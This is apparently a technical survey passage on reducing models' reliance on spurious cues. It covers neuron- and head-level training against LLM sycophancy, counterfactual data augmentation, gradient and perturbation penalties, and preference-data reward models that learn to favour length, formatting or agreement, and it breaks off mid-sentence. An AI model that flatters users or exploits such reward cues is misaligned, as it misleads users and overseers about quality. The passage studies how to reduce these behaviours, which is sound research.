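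Training reduced the direct effect of one of the most influential heads from 3.77% to 0.64%, even though the loss did not include this measure. The change generalised poorly to other forms of sycophancy. On questions about opinions, the share of answers matching the user's view fell only from 83.5% to 81.3%.

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained only selected neurons in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They first trained a linear probe to detect sycophancy from sparse autoencoder features, then used its weights to score each neuron in the MLP blocks. During further training, they set the gradients of all but about the top 3% of neurons to zero. Because the probe measures whether sycophancy is present in the features, this procedure doesn't show that the selected neurons influence sycophantic answers.

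The results depended on the subject. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model preferred the sycophantic answer to a neutral one.

| Questions | 2B before | 2B after | 9B before | 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language research | 91.3 | 50.0 | 98.6 | 83.4 |
| Philosophy | 90.4 | 50.2 | 98.7 | 60.8 |
| Politics | 50.2 | 79.6 | 74.2 | 86.1 |

O'Brien and colleagues list the political questions among the improvements, but their figures show that sycophancy increased there in both models. The scores near 50% are also hard to interpret, because a model choosing at random would score the same. Because the comparison did not include random neurons or tests of unrelated abilities, it can't show whether the choice of neurons mattered or whether the update was as selective as intended.

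### When components are redundant or shared

Ranking components one at a time can fail completely if several of them carry the same cue. Suppose two heads each detect a water background, with outputs $g_1$ and $g_2$ that are 1 for water and 0 for land, and the model's score for "waterbird" is

$$s = b + \max(g_1, g_2),$$

where $b$ is the contribution of the bird. On a photograph with water, deleting either head leaves the maximum at 1, so both heads have an influence of zero. Deleting both lowers the score by 1. A ranking would put these heads at the bottom, although together they carry the entire effect of the background. If training could change only the top-ranked components, it could not remove this pathway. It could at best teach other components to counteract it.

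Sycophancy may have this kind of redundancy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted Gemma-2 to be agreeable out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. For each motive, they found a few directions that captured how the prompt changed the model's activations. Adding these directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. But removing them from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer. This is a demanding comparison, since zeroing a layer disrupts much more than sycophancy, and they removed the directions only at the last word position. Still, the result shows that directions that are enough to produce a behaviour may not be necessary for it.

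Probes can make a cue look more concentrated than it is. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that probes detected sycophancy accurately in only a small set of heads, mostly in the middle layers. Many other components may still affect the answer.

Masking may also have no effect because the model doesn't rely on the cue, so the result alone doesn't show that other components carry it too. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a head that attended to text in the corner of 62% of 200 chest X-rays. Painting over the text shifted the head's attention towards the lungs. In a classifier for chest diseases, however, zeroing the head changed 4.9% of predictions on the images where it attended to the corner and 5.2% on the others. Zeroing two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude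 that other components carry the same information. But they measured how the text affected attention, not how it affected the diagnosis, so the classifier may not have relied on the text. They also chose the two extra heads for their narrowly focused attention, which does not show that those heads respond to text.

The opposite problem arises when a component carries both the cue and something useful, because masking then removes both. Madasu, Lal and Howard report in *Pruning the Paradox* that the most informative heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, improve performance but also amplify bias. Restricted updates change a component's weights instead of deleting it, so they could in principle separate the two functions, but they may not. When Chen and colleagues trained the most influential MLP block along with the 64 heads, the model apologised less often, but its accuracy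 before any challenge fell from 47.0% to 43.6%.

*Causal Head Gating* uses task performance to learn a gate for every attention head, and classifies heads as helpful, harmful or irrelevant to the task. If the cue predicts the labels in the data used to learn the gates, a head that carries the cue will count as helpful, so the researcher still needs examples in which the cue points to the wrong label.

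Another approach is to make the heads more specialised before removing any. *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization* (2023) trains an image model so that its heads rely on different features. With ordinary training, the heads partly separated the spurious and core features. After the diversity training, most heads predicted only one of the two, so researchers could remove the heads that predicted the spurious feature with less damage to the core feature.

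## How does counterfactual data augmentation work with influence scores, and when is it better?

*Counterfactual data augmentation* reduces reliance on a cue by changing the training data instead of the loss. Researchers copy an example, change only one feature, and add the copy to the training data with the right label. The copies provide counterexamples that the original data lack. Influence scores can help researchers choose which features to change.

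Edited examples tend to work better than a gradient penalty when the edits are realistic and cover the full range of the cue. They test the model's output after a large change to the input, whereas a gradient only measures the slope at one point. A penalty is more useful when the cue is hard to edit or spreads over many inputs. Using both gave the best results in several experiments.

### Core edits and cue edits

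An edit can break the link between cue and label in two ways. A *core edit* changes the core feature, and therefore the label, but keeps the cue. In a photograph of a duck on a lake, it would replace the duck with a woodland bird and change the label from "waterbird" to "landbird". A *cue edit* changes the cue and keeps the label, for example by replacing the lake with a forest.

In the toy model, the duck on the lake has $b = g = 1$ and a score of $w_b + w_g$. After the core edit the score is $-w_b + w_g$, which should be negative. After the cue edit it is $w_b - w_g$, which should be positive. These are the same requirement, so with the logistic loss either edit gives a total loss of

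$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(w_b + w_g)}\big) + \log\big(1 + e^{-(w_b - w_g)}\big).$$

Changing the sign of $w_g$ only swaps the two terms, and their sum is convex, so for any $w_b$ the sum is smallest at $w_g = 0$. Training on the edited pairs therefore favours ignoring the background, as an influence penalty does.

Making a cue edit requires knowing what the cue is, while making a core edit requires only an understanding of the task. A core edit changes the label and leaves every cue in place, including cues that nobody has noticed.

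### Rewritten film reviews

The best-known core edits come from a project in which Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that positive ones became negative and vice versa, making only the changes that the new label required. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, describe the effect on a simple classifier that gives each word a weight. When trained on the original reviews, the classifier gave "horror" one of its most negative weights and "romance" one of its most positive, although both words only name a genre. A rewritten horror review still contains "horror" but has the opposite label. Classifiers trained on both versions gave such words little weight and also did better on tweets and on Amazon and Yelp reviews.

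To test whether people can identify the core feature in a text, Kaushik and colleagues replaced parts of the training reviews with noise. A classifier trained on about 1,700 original reviews got 87.8% accuracy on film reviews and 79.9% on Yelp. When they replaced the passages that people had marked as relevant to the sentiment, accuracy fell by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp. When they replaced everything else, accuracy fell by about 10 points on film reviews but rose by 1.5 points on Yelp. This pattern did not appear when the passages were chosen automatically from a model's attention.

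Human editing also worked better than an automatic method that converts positive reviews into negative ones and vice versa. With the same simple type of classifier, training on the human edits gave 5 to 16.4 points more accuracy on Amazon reviews than training on the automatic ones, and 3.7 to 17.8 points more on Yelp.

Kaushik and colleagues use a small regression model to explain why a classifier relies on a cue at all when the core feature is available. Suppose a core feature and a cue share a common cause $z$:

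$$x_1 = z + e_1, \qquad x_2 = z + e_2, \qquad y = x_1 + e_3,$$

where $z$ and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. If the model sees $x_1$ exactly, least squares gives the cue $x_2$ a weight of zero. If the model sees $x_1$ only through further noise of variance 1, the weights become 0.6 for the core feature and 0.2 for the cue, because the cue helps to reconstruct what the noise obscures. A core edit sets $x_1$ independently of $z$. The cue then has no link to the label, and its weight falls to zero even though the noise remains. Text is not noisy in this sense, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of it has a similar effect.

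### How an edit relates to a gradient

A cue edit and a gradient penalty are closely related when the edit is small. Let the edit change an input or an activation from $x$ to $x + \delta$. By the definition of the gradient,

$$s(x + \delta) - s(x) \approx \langle \nabla s(x), \delta\rangle,$$

so the squared difference between the two outputs is approximately

$$\big(s(x + \delta) - s(x)\big)^2 \approx \langle \nabla s(x), \delta\rangle^2.$$

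If $\delta = \epsilon v$, where $v$ is the unit vector for the cue, the right-hand side is $\epsilon^2\langle\nabla s(x), v\rangle^2$, which is the gradient penalty along $v$ multiplied by the squared size of the edit. Training a model to give both versions the same score is therefore nearly the same as penalising its gradient along $v$.

Augmentation usually adds the edited copy with its label instead of penalising the difference in scores. The link still holds, and in one case it is exact. Take a linear readout with weight $k$ along the cue, a squared-error loss, and copies in which random noise $\eta$ of variance $\sigma^2$ shifts the cue. The average loss on these copies is

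$$\mathbb{E}\big(y - s - k\eta\big)^2 = (y - s)^2 + \sigma^2 k^2.$$

Training on the noisy copies is thus the same as training on the originals with an influence penalty of strength $\lambda = \sigma^2$.

The approximation can fail badly for larger edits. For example, the score $s = 2u + u^2$ has slope 2 at $u = 0$. Changing the cue $u$ by 0.1 changes the score by 0.21, so the squared difference is 0.044, close to the predicted 0.04. Changing $u$ by 2 changes the score by 8, so the squared difference is 64 instead of the predicted 16. As in the earlier ReLU example, the edit is then a better guide than the slope to how much the model relies on the cue, provided that the edit changes only the cue.

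### Gradient supervision

Core edits can also show which way a gradient *should* point. In 2020 Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel proposed *gradient supervision*, which adds a loss on pairs of examples with different labels. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two, taken from the negative example to the positive one. The extra loss is

$$1 - \frac{\langle \nabla s(x), \delta\rangle}{\|\nabla s(x)\|\,\|\delta\|},$$

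which is zero when the gradient points exactly along the edit and 1 when it is at right angles to it.

In the toy model, for example, the difference between a landbird on water and a waterbird on water is $(2, 0)$, and the gradient of the score is $(w_b, w_g)$. The loss is about 0.29 with weights $(1.5, 1.5)$ and zero with weights $(3, 0)$.

The loss depends only on the gradient's direction, so nobody has to specify how large the gradient should be, which was the difficulty with requiring large gradients on relevant pixels. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) reports that combining edited examples with additional training objectives like this one improved accuracy on data unlike the training set. But the loss discourages reliance on everything the edit left unchanged. If a task has two core features and the edit changes only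 one, gradient supervision pushes the model away from the other.

### Keeping a feature's real effect

The methods so far are designed to eliminate a cue's effect on the output. That can be too strict, because a feature that is overweighted in training may still be informative. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) gives the example of a film review containing the rating "8/10". The rating can mislead a classifier when the text is clearly hostile, but it is useful evidence of the reviewer's opinion when the text is ambiguous.

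They therefore first estimate the feature's true effect $\tau$, the average change in the correct label when the feature appears and the rest of the text stays the same. Let $t_i$ be 1 if text $i$ contains the feature and 0 otherwise, and let $x_i$ be the rest of the text. The simplest estimate comes from training a model $h$ and switching the feature on and off in its input. But this model has learned from the same confounded data, so it may exaggerate the effect. Bansal and Sharma add a correction based on the model's errors:

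$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[h(x_i, 1) - h(x_i, 0)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i\,\big(y_i - h(x_i, t_i)\big).$$

The weight $r_i$ is large for unusual combinations, such as a hostile review with a high rating, so systematic errors on those texts change the estimate. The usual way to get $r_i$ is to divide by the estimated probability that such a text contains the feature. If that probability is 1%, the weight is 100, and a few texts can dominate the result. Bansal and Sharma instead train a network to produce the weights directly by minimising the average of

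$$r(x, t)^2 - 2\big[r(x, 1) - r(x, 0)\big],$$

which involves no division by small probabilities.

They tested the estimators on online comments with an artificial feature whose true effect they had set. In one strongly confounded case, the true effect was 0.5. The average error was 0.17 for the simple estimate, 0.31 for the correction based on probabilities, and 0.02 for their version.

The estimate then determines the labels of the edited examples. For each training text, Bansal and Sharma make a copy with the feature added or removed. The larger the estimated effect, the more likely the copy's label is to change. They also describe a penalty version,

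$$\lambda\,\big(s(x, 1) - s(x, 0) - \hat\tau\big)^2,$$

which is a swap penalty with a target of $\hat\tau$ instead of zero. They chose augmentation because it was easier to optimise and to scale up.

In film reviews, they replaced ratings of 7 to 9 with a marker word and deleted ratings of 2 to 4. The marker's effect was 0.72 by the simple estimate and 0.53 by the corrected one. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The four groups are positive and negative reviews, each with or without the marker.

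| Training | All reviews | Average over groups | Negative reviews with marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 56.3 | 5.8 |
| Augmented, estimated effect | 89.4 | 63.4 | 15.3 |
| Augmented, zero effect | 89.3 | 68.0 | 33.3 |
| Group DRO | 82.3 | 73.4 | 55.6 |
| Marker removed from the text | 78.7 | 76.8 | 79.4 |

Unlike group DRO and removing the marker, augmentation improved the group average without lowering overall accuracy. But the model still misclassified most of the negative reviews that had a high rating. Matching the estimated effect had no clear advantage over aiming for zero on these reviews, though it gave slightly higher overall accuracy on two sets of online comments.

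The estimate can also preserve a bias in the labels. In a dataset of comments that people had rated for toxicity, the estimated effect of the word "gay" was about 22 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for "guys". Bansal and Sharma suggest this may reflect annotator bias. If it does, training a classifier to match the estimate would teach it the annotators' prejudice, so someone still has to decide which effects are legitimate.

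### Mixing concepts into other classes

DISC, the concept-bank search described earlier, uses its scores to choose the edits during training. A concept's score measures how unstable its link to a class is, not how strongly it influences the output. In each epoch, Wu and colleagues do the following:

1. Regroup the clusters at random into new environments and recompute every concept's score.
2. For each class, pick from the concepts most strongly associated with it, with a probability proportional to their scores, and take pictures of them from the bank.
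3. Blend these pictures into training images from the *other* classes, so that beds, for instance, appear with dogs as well as cats:

$$x' = m\,x + (1 - m)\,x_{\text{concept}},$$

where $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The label stays that of the original image $x$.

4. Train on the blended images.

These edits change the cue only roughly. Blending overlays two pictures rather than creating a realistic dog on a bed, but it makes the bed less useful for identifying cats.

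Wu and colleagues tested whether the scores matter by choosing concepts at random instead, which gave worse results. Scores computed once and kept fixed also did worse than updated scores. On satellite photographs and skin lesions, fixed scores did even worse than random choice, because the model could come to rely more on other concepts while training suppressed the chosen ones.

When DISC was trained on skin lesions, the average score of the three most suspicious concepts fell almost to zero, whereas in ordinary training it rose and stayed high. DISC's accuracy gains varied across datasets. On satellite photographs, its accuracy in the worst region was 36.1%, compared with 32.3% for ordinary training and 35.7% for ordinary training with standard image augmentation, so the concept scores contributed little there.

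### Edits that change only some core features

The crowd workers who rewrote reviews had to change the label with as few changes as possible, so they tended to make the same kinds of edits. Joshi and He show that this can backfire. If every edit changes one core feature but not a second, the second stays the same while the label flips, so it looks exactly like a spurious cue in the training data.

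Their toy model makes this precise. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each feature is $y$ times its mean plus noise of variance 1. The squared means of all the core features add up to 1. Edited features contribute $p$ of this total and unedited ones $1 - p$. The squared means of the cues also add up to 1. Least squares then gives each feature a weight proportional to its mean:

| Training data | Edited core features | Other core features | Cues |
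|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Edits to all core features | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Edits to some core features | $1/(1+p)$ | 0 | 0 |

Models trained on incomplete edits correctly ignore the cues, but they also ignore useful information. On new data where the cues are unrelated to the label, we can measure how far each model's predictions are from those of the ideal model in the middle row. The mean squared difference is $1/6$ without edits and

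$$\frac{1 - p}{2(1 + p)}$$

with incomplete ones. For $p = 0.25$ this is 0.3, so the edits make the model worse than no edits would. For $p = 0.75$ it is 0.07, so they help. The two are equal at $p = 0.5$. Joshi and He state a higher threshold of about 0.767, which these formulas do not reproduce, but the qualitative conclusion is the same.

They found the same problem in real data for the sentence-pair task described earlier. They sorted human edits by type, such as inserting words or replacing single words. Each training set had 700 original examples and 700 edited versions, and the comparison set had the same number of unedited examples. A model trained on insertions got 79.3% on new insertions, but it did worse than the model trained without edits on single-word replacements (67.8% compared with 75.2%) and on negation edits (55.0% compared with 69.3%).

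With the size of the training set fixed, including more types of edit improved accuracy on a different collection of sentence pairs. Collecting more human edits did not keep helping, and edited data had an advantage over ordinary examples only below about 2,000 examples. With RoBERTa, a stronger pretrained language model than BERT, training on the full set of edits gave 70.0% accuracy on the other collection, compared with 73.8% for the same number of ordinary examples.

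Human edits can even strengthen a cue. People can easily make one sentence contradict another by inserting "not", so the edited data linked negation with contradiction more strongly than the original data. On test pairs where a negation word is misleading, accuracy was 49.6% after training on the edits and 57.5% without them. The edits also strengthened the link between word overlap and the answer "implies".

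### Edits that depend on the editor's guess

Cue edits have a different weakness, because an editor has to imagine what the example would have looked like with another value of the cue. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, use a hypothetical classifier that judges whether product reviews are helpful. The reviewer's opinion of the product is the cue. Nine reviewers in ten are straightforward and the rest are sarcastic:

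| | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | positive tone | negative tone |
| Sarcastic | neutral tone | positive tone |

Suppose an editor has to reverse the reviewer's opinion in a helpful review with a positive tone. The reviewer is probably straightforward and likes the product, so the editor writes a negative version. But there is a one-in-ten chance that the reviewer is sarcastic and dislikes the product. If that reviewer had liked it, the review would have been neutral. An editor who always assumes the most likely reading never writes the neutral version, and the classifier can still treat neutral reviews differently.

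In this example, the gap matters only if the training data contain no neutral reviews. Only a sarcastic reviewer who likes the product would write in a neutral tone, so editing a neutral review would produce a positive one and supply the missing pair. Mouli and colleagues prove that, in general, other training examples are not guaranteed to fill such a gap. They propose covering all the likely readings, for example by giving each editor a reading to assume. They did not test how often the problem arises with real editors.

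### Penalties and edits on the same images

Image experiments allow a direct comparison because researchers can often separate the object from the background. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, used about 45,000 photographs from nine broad classes. For core edits, they erased the object and used an image generator to fill the hole to match the background. The edited image has no natural label, so they trained the classifier to give the original class a low probability $p$, using the loss $-\log(1 - p)$. For cue edits, they shuffled the background pixels and kept the label. They compared both kinds of edit with a penalty on the gradient at background pixels.

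| Training | Original test images (%) | Background from another class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 47.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 82.5 | 48.5 |
| Core edits | 80.5 | 50.0 |
| Cue edits | 83.5 | 53.3 |
| Core and cue edits | 81.2 | 54.2 |
| Both edits and penalty | 81.9 | 55.5 |

Results varied by up to about two points between training runs, so the benefit of adding the penalty to both edits is uncertain. The advantage of cue edits over the penalty alone is clearer. But core edits did the most to reduce reliance on the background, which Chang and colleagues measured by how much a misleading background raised the probability of the class it suggested. They think cue edits also helped the network recognise the objects, because each object appeared more often in training.

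A much stronger gradient penalty made the network's heatmaps focus on the object about as much as cue edits did, but the network's accuracy on misleading backgrounds was 45.9%, lower than with ordinary training. A network can have small background gradients on the images researchers inspect and still classify badly when the background changes.

### Gradients between the training points

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, explain how this can happen. A gradient penalty controls the slope at the training examples but not between them. Suppose that the score in the toy model is

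$$s = b + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(3g - g^3\big).$$

The score's slope along the background is $\tfrac{3}{2}(1 - g^2)$, which is zero for both water ($g = 1$) and land ($g = -1$), so the penalty is zero on every training image. Yet moving a waterbird from water to land still lowers its score from 2 to 0, because the slope is positive between these two values of $g$.

Heo and colleagues found this behaviour in a small network with two inputs, trained with the penalty. The boundary between the classes ran parallel to the cue's axis at every training point but curved elsewhere. They also proved that for Gaussian processes, a family of random functions, the penalty guarantees that the cue has a small overall effect only if the functions are very smooth. In practice, people make networks smoother by keeping all the weights small, which also weakens the response to core features.

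The alternative is to change the irrelevant features and train the model to give the right answer anyway. If a mask $m$ marks the irrelevant pixels, the loss is

$$\ell(x) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon| \le \kappa} \ell(x + \epsilon \odot m),$$

where $\epsilon \odot m$ is a change to the marked pixels only, $\kappa$ limits its size for each pixel, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term. Finding the worst change exactly is usually infeasible. Heo and colleagues tried averaging over random changes, searching for a bad change by following the gradient, and computing an upper bound on the loss from intervals of possible pixel values. For Gaussian processes, they prove a limit on the remaining effect of the cue, which becomes smaller as training covers more of the cue's range.

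### When there are many irrelevant features

Perturbations work less well when the cue occupies many inputs. In an example from Heo and colleagues, $D$ irrelevant features all equal the label $y$, and a single core feature equals $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training uses copies in which each irrelevant feature has its own added noise, here with variance 1. The best linear model gives the core feature a weight of

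$$\frac{K}{K + D}$$

and each irrelevant feature a weight of $1/(K + D)$. The noise makes each irrelevant feature unreliable on its own, but averaging many of them cancels it. For $K = 10$, ten irrelevant features together get half the total weight, and a thousand get 99%.

In this linear problem, a gradient penalty with $\lambda = 1$ would give exactly the same weights, because of the identity between noise and penalties derived above. The penalty is more practical because $\lambda$ can be raised a thousandfold without changing the images, whereas noise with a thousand times the variance would push pixels far outside their normal range.

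Heo and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks. The first is their difficult version of Decoy MNIST, in which half of each image is a decoy whose colour reveals the label. The second uses photographs of plant leaves, where the background can reveal whether a leaf is diseased. The third uses skin-lesion images that contain the coloured patches described earlier. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

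| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random changes | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Search for the worst change | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Search and penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Bounds and penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

Random changes did worst among the new methods, as the linear example suggests for large decoys. On the digits, combining a penalty with perturbations nearly doubled the accuracy of either alone. The gradients may explain this. The penalty made the gradient on decoy pixels tiny, but it also shrank the gradient on the digits, so the ratio of decoy to digit gradient was 0.26. Interval bounds left a much larger gradient on the decoy but a ratio of only 0.05. The combination made both the decoy gradient and the ratio small.

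Combining the search with a penalty helped much less on the photographs, and for leaves the search alone did slightly better. For skin lesions, the combination raised accuracy in the worst group, benign lesions without a patch, from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered it from 79.6% to 70.4% on cancerous ones.

Compute also limits these methods. The search requires several extra passes through the network for each batch. The interval bounds become too loose to be useful in large networks, and Heo and colleagues recommend them only for networks with fewer than about four layers.

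### Penalising the steepest point nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, combine the two ideas in a single term. Their method, *R4* ("robustly right for the right reasons"), penalises the largest gradient that occurs anywhere in a region around each training example:

$$\lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon} \big\|m \odot \nabla s(x + m \odot \xi)\big\|.$$

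In the staircase example, the ordinary penalty is zero, but the slope reaches 1.5 halfway between water and land. R4 detects this if the region extends that far. If the slope stays below $\delta^*$ throughout the region, moving the cue a distance $\epsilon$ within it can change the score by at most $\delta^*\epsilon$. R4 thus limits the effect of real changes without requiring the whole network to be smooth.

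Finding the maximum is again too hard to do exactly, so Ghitu and colleagues tried random sampling, a gradient-based search and interval bounds. They report these worst-group accuracies in per cent:

| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient penalty | 85.4 | 64.8 | 63.0 |
| Interval bounds on the loss, with penalty | 88.1 | 76.0 | 70.9 |
| R4, random sampling | 88.9 | 66.5 | 78.2 |
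| R4, search | 89.5 | 79.2 | 66.7 |
| R4, interval bounds | 94.7 | 82.3 | 71.5 |

These figures are not comparable with those of Heo and colleagues, who used a harder version of the digits. Some also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points for leaves with random sampling. The best R4 variant beat the older methods on every dataset, but which variant was best depended on the dataset. The version with interval bounds was the most consistent in the table, and it kept most of its accuracy when only a fifth of the training images had masks, but Ghitu and colleagues did not report it for their larger image and text models. On film reviews with a planted cue, the search version raised a BERT model's worst-group accuracy to 83.0%, compared with 64.7% for the ordinary penalty, again with large variation between runs.

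### Letting the model's mistakes choose the edits

All these image methods need someone to mark the irrelevant pixels. *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* avoids this by using the biased model itself to find the edits. Delzer and Bender describe the procedure:

1. Take a training image and change it, guided by the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier, until the classifier changes its answer. An image generator keeps the result realistic.
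2. Ask a *teacher*, such as a medical expert, whether the correct label has changed.
3. If it hasn't, the edit changed only something irrelevant. Add the edited image to the training data with its original label.
4. If the label has changed, discard the image.
5. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

Suppose a classifier for smiling faces relies on a watermark. The procedure might change the classifier's prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making the watermark bolder. The teacher still labels the image "not smiling", so it becomes a cue edit that targets the feature the classifier relied on. Nobody has to name the watermark, mark its pixels or label the groups. The share of edits that change the correct label is also a rough measure of progress, because it should rise as the classifier comes to rely on the core feature.

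Delzer and Bender's 2026 reproducibility study compared counterfactual distillation with group DRO, last-layer retraining, the gradient penalty RR-ClArC, and a method that removes the cue's direction from the activations. The training sets were small, and the cue almost always matched the label in both the training and validation data. Counterfactual distillation improved accuracy on new data most consistently, possibly partly because the other methods need group labels, which were hard to obtain automatically when the smallest groups had very few images.

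The result supports using edits when examples that contradict the cue are scarce, but it is not an independent test, because Bender also co-developed the method. The teacher also provides a great deal of information, since every generated image has to be judged by either a person or an unbiased model, which researchers would rarely have. The number of images to generate and judge grows quickly with the number of classes, because each edit covers only one change of class.

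## How is reliance on cues reduced when models learn from preferences?

Developers train chatbots partly on comparisons between answers. A person or another model reads a prompt with two answers and marks one as better, and a reward model learns to give that answer a higher score. The better answer often differs in other ways too. It may be longer, contain more headings and bullet points, or agree more readily with the user, and the reward model can learn to score those features instead of quality.

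### The preference margin

Let $R(x, y)$ be the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. For a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the *preference margin* is

$$m = R(x, y^+) - R(x, y^-).$$

Reward models usually train on the *Bradley–Terry loss*, $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin and $\sigma(m) = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$ is the predicted probability that the chosen answer is the better one. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69, and a margin of 2 gives a probability of 88% and a loss of 0.13.

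The loss depends only on how the two answers differ. Suppose the reward is $w_q q + w_\ell \ell$, where $q$ is quality and $\ell$ is length. If the chosen answer is one unit better and one unit longer in every pair, the margin is always $w_q + w_\ell$, so the data can't determine the two weights separately. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) accordingly labels length by comparison, recording only whether the chosen answer is longer.

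A cue can predict the labels better than anything else the model learns. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. A rule that picks the answer with the phrase, and guesses when both or neither have it, is right on $0.64 + 0.16 = 80\%$ of such pairs. An ordinary reward model trained without the phrase got 70.6% of test pairs right. When trained on the altered data, it got 59.2% right on test pairs where the phrase appeared equally often in chosen and rejected answers.

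The influence measures described earlier also apply to the margin. *reward-lens* points out that a standard reward model's score is an affine function of the last activation $h$, given by $\langle w_r, h\rangle + b_r$. A cue direction $v$ at that layer therefore contributes $(a^+ - a^-)\langle w_r, v\rangle$ to the margin, where $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the two answers' coordinates along $v$. A swap in which each answer is the other's partner has an effect of the same size.

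*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss, but the reward comes from the chatbot's own probabilities:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before training, and $\beta$ scales the margin. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the margin is $\beta(\ln 2 + \ln 2) \approx 1.39\beta$.

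### Rewriting the surface of an answer

One way to test a reward model for reliance on formatting is to change the formatting and see how far the margin moves. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, do this throughout training. They first apply fixed rules to each chosen answer to make versions with different formatting, wording or tone, and discard any version that strays too far from the original. In mathematics and code, the numbers and other key elements have to stay the same. The prompt and the rejected answer don't change, so the rejected answer's score cancels out of the comparison. For version $k$, the shift in the margin is

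$$\Delta_k = \big|R(x, y^+) - R(x, y^{\mathrm{cf}}_k)\big|.$$

This measures influence as a swap does, but it changes the text and doesn't require finding a direction inside the model.

The sensitivity score $S$ of a pair is the average shift plus a constant times the share of versions for which the margin turns negative. Liu and colleagues then weight the pair's loss by

$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - S).$$

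Suppose a chosen answer leads by a margin of 0.8, which falls to 0.5 when its bullet points are removed. The score is 0.3, so the pair gets 70% of its normal weight. If removing the bullet points instead reverses the preference, with a margin of $-0.2$, the shift alone is 1.0 and the pair gets the minimum weight of 10%.

Reweighting is less selective than an influence penalty because it reduces everything the model could learn from a pair, including what makes one answer better. Reward models trained this way were still less sensitive to surface rewrites than ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on three benchmarks, scoring each model by the percentage of comparisons it got right. In the hard part of RM-Bench, surface features tend to favour the wrong answer.

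| Model and training | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, all | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary | 91.3 | 41.3 | 69.0 | 83.2 | 63.5 |
| 4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 85.5 | 66.1 |
| 8B, ordinary | 90.3 | 49.8 | 72.2 | 86.9 | 67.9 |
| 8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 54.4 | 74.2 | 87.5 | 68.0 |

The gains are largest on the hard pairs, as expected if the method reduces reliance on style. But on these pairs the smaller model only rises from below chance to chance, so it has lost a bias towards the wrong answer without learning to recognise the right one. The larger model hardly improves on RewardBench 2.

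The scores have to be updated as the model trains. When Liu and colleagues computed them once before training, the 4B model's overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 66.4%, lower than with no reweighting. Computing them once after a short warm-up gave 67.7%, and more frequent updates gave steadily better results. An untrained reward model has not yet learned to rely on any cue, so its sensitivity is a poor guide to which pairs will later cause problems. DISC's fixed concept scores failed in a similar way on some image datasets.

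Whoever writes the rules also has to anticipate the cue, because a surface feature that no rule changes does not affect the score. Liu and colleagues tested only the chosen answers, although rejected answers can contain cues too.

### Pairs that differ in quality, and ties

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies core edits, which avoid the need to list cues, to preference data. Its method, *Crome*, uses a language model to name the qualities that should matter for a prompt, such as accuracy or relevance, and then to rewrite an answer so that one of these qualities is better or worse. The original answer and the rewrite form a new pair, with the better one labeled as chosen and the other as rejected.

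Such a rewrite can change a cue along with the quality. Adding missing facts makes an answer more complete but also longer, so the new pair may still reward length. Crome therefore takes the same two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the pair counts as a tie, and any difference in reward must come from something other than how well the answers address the question. The full loss is

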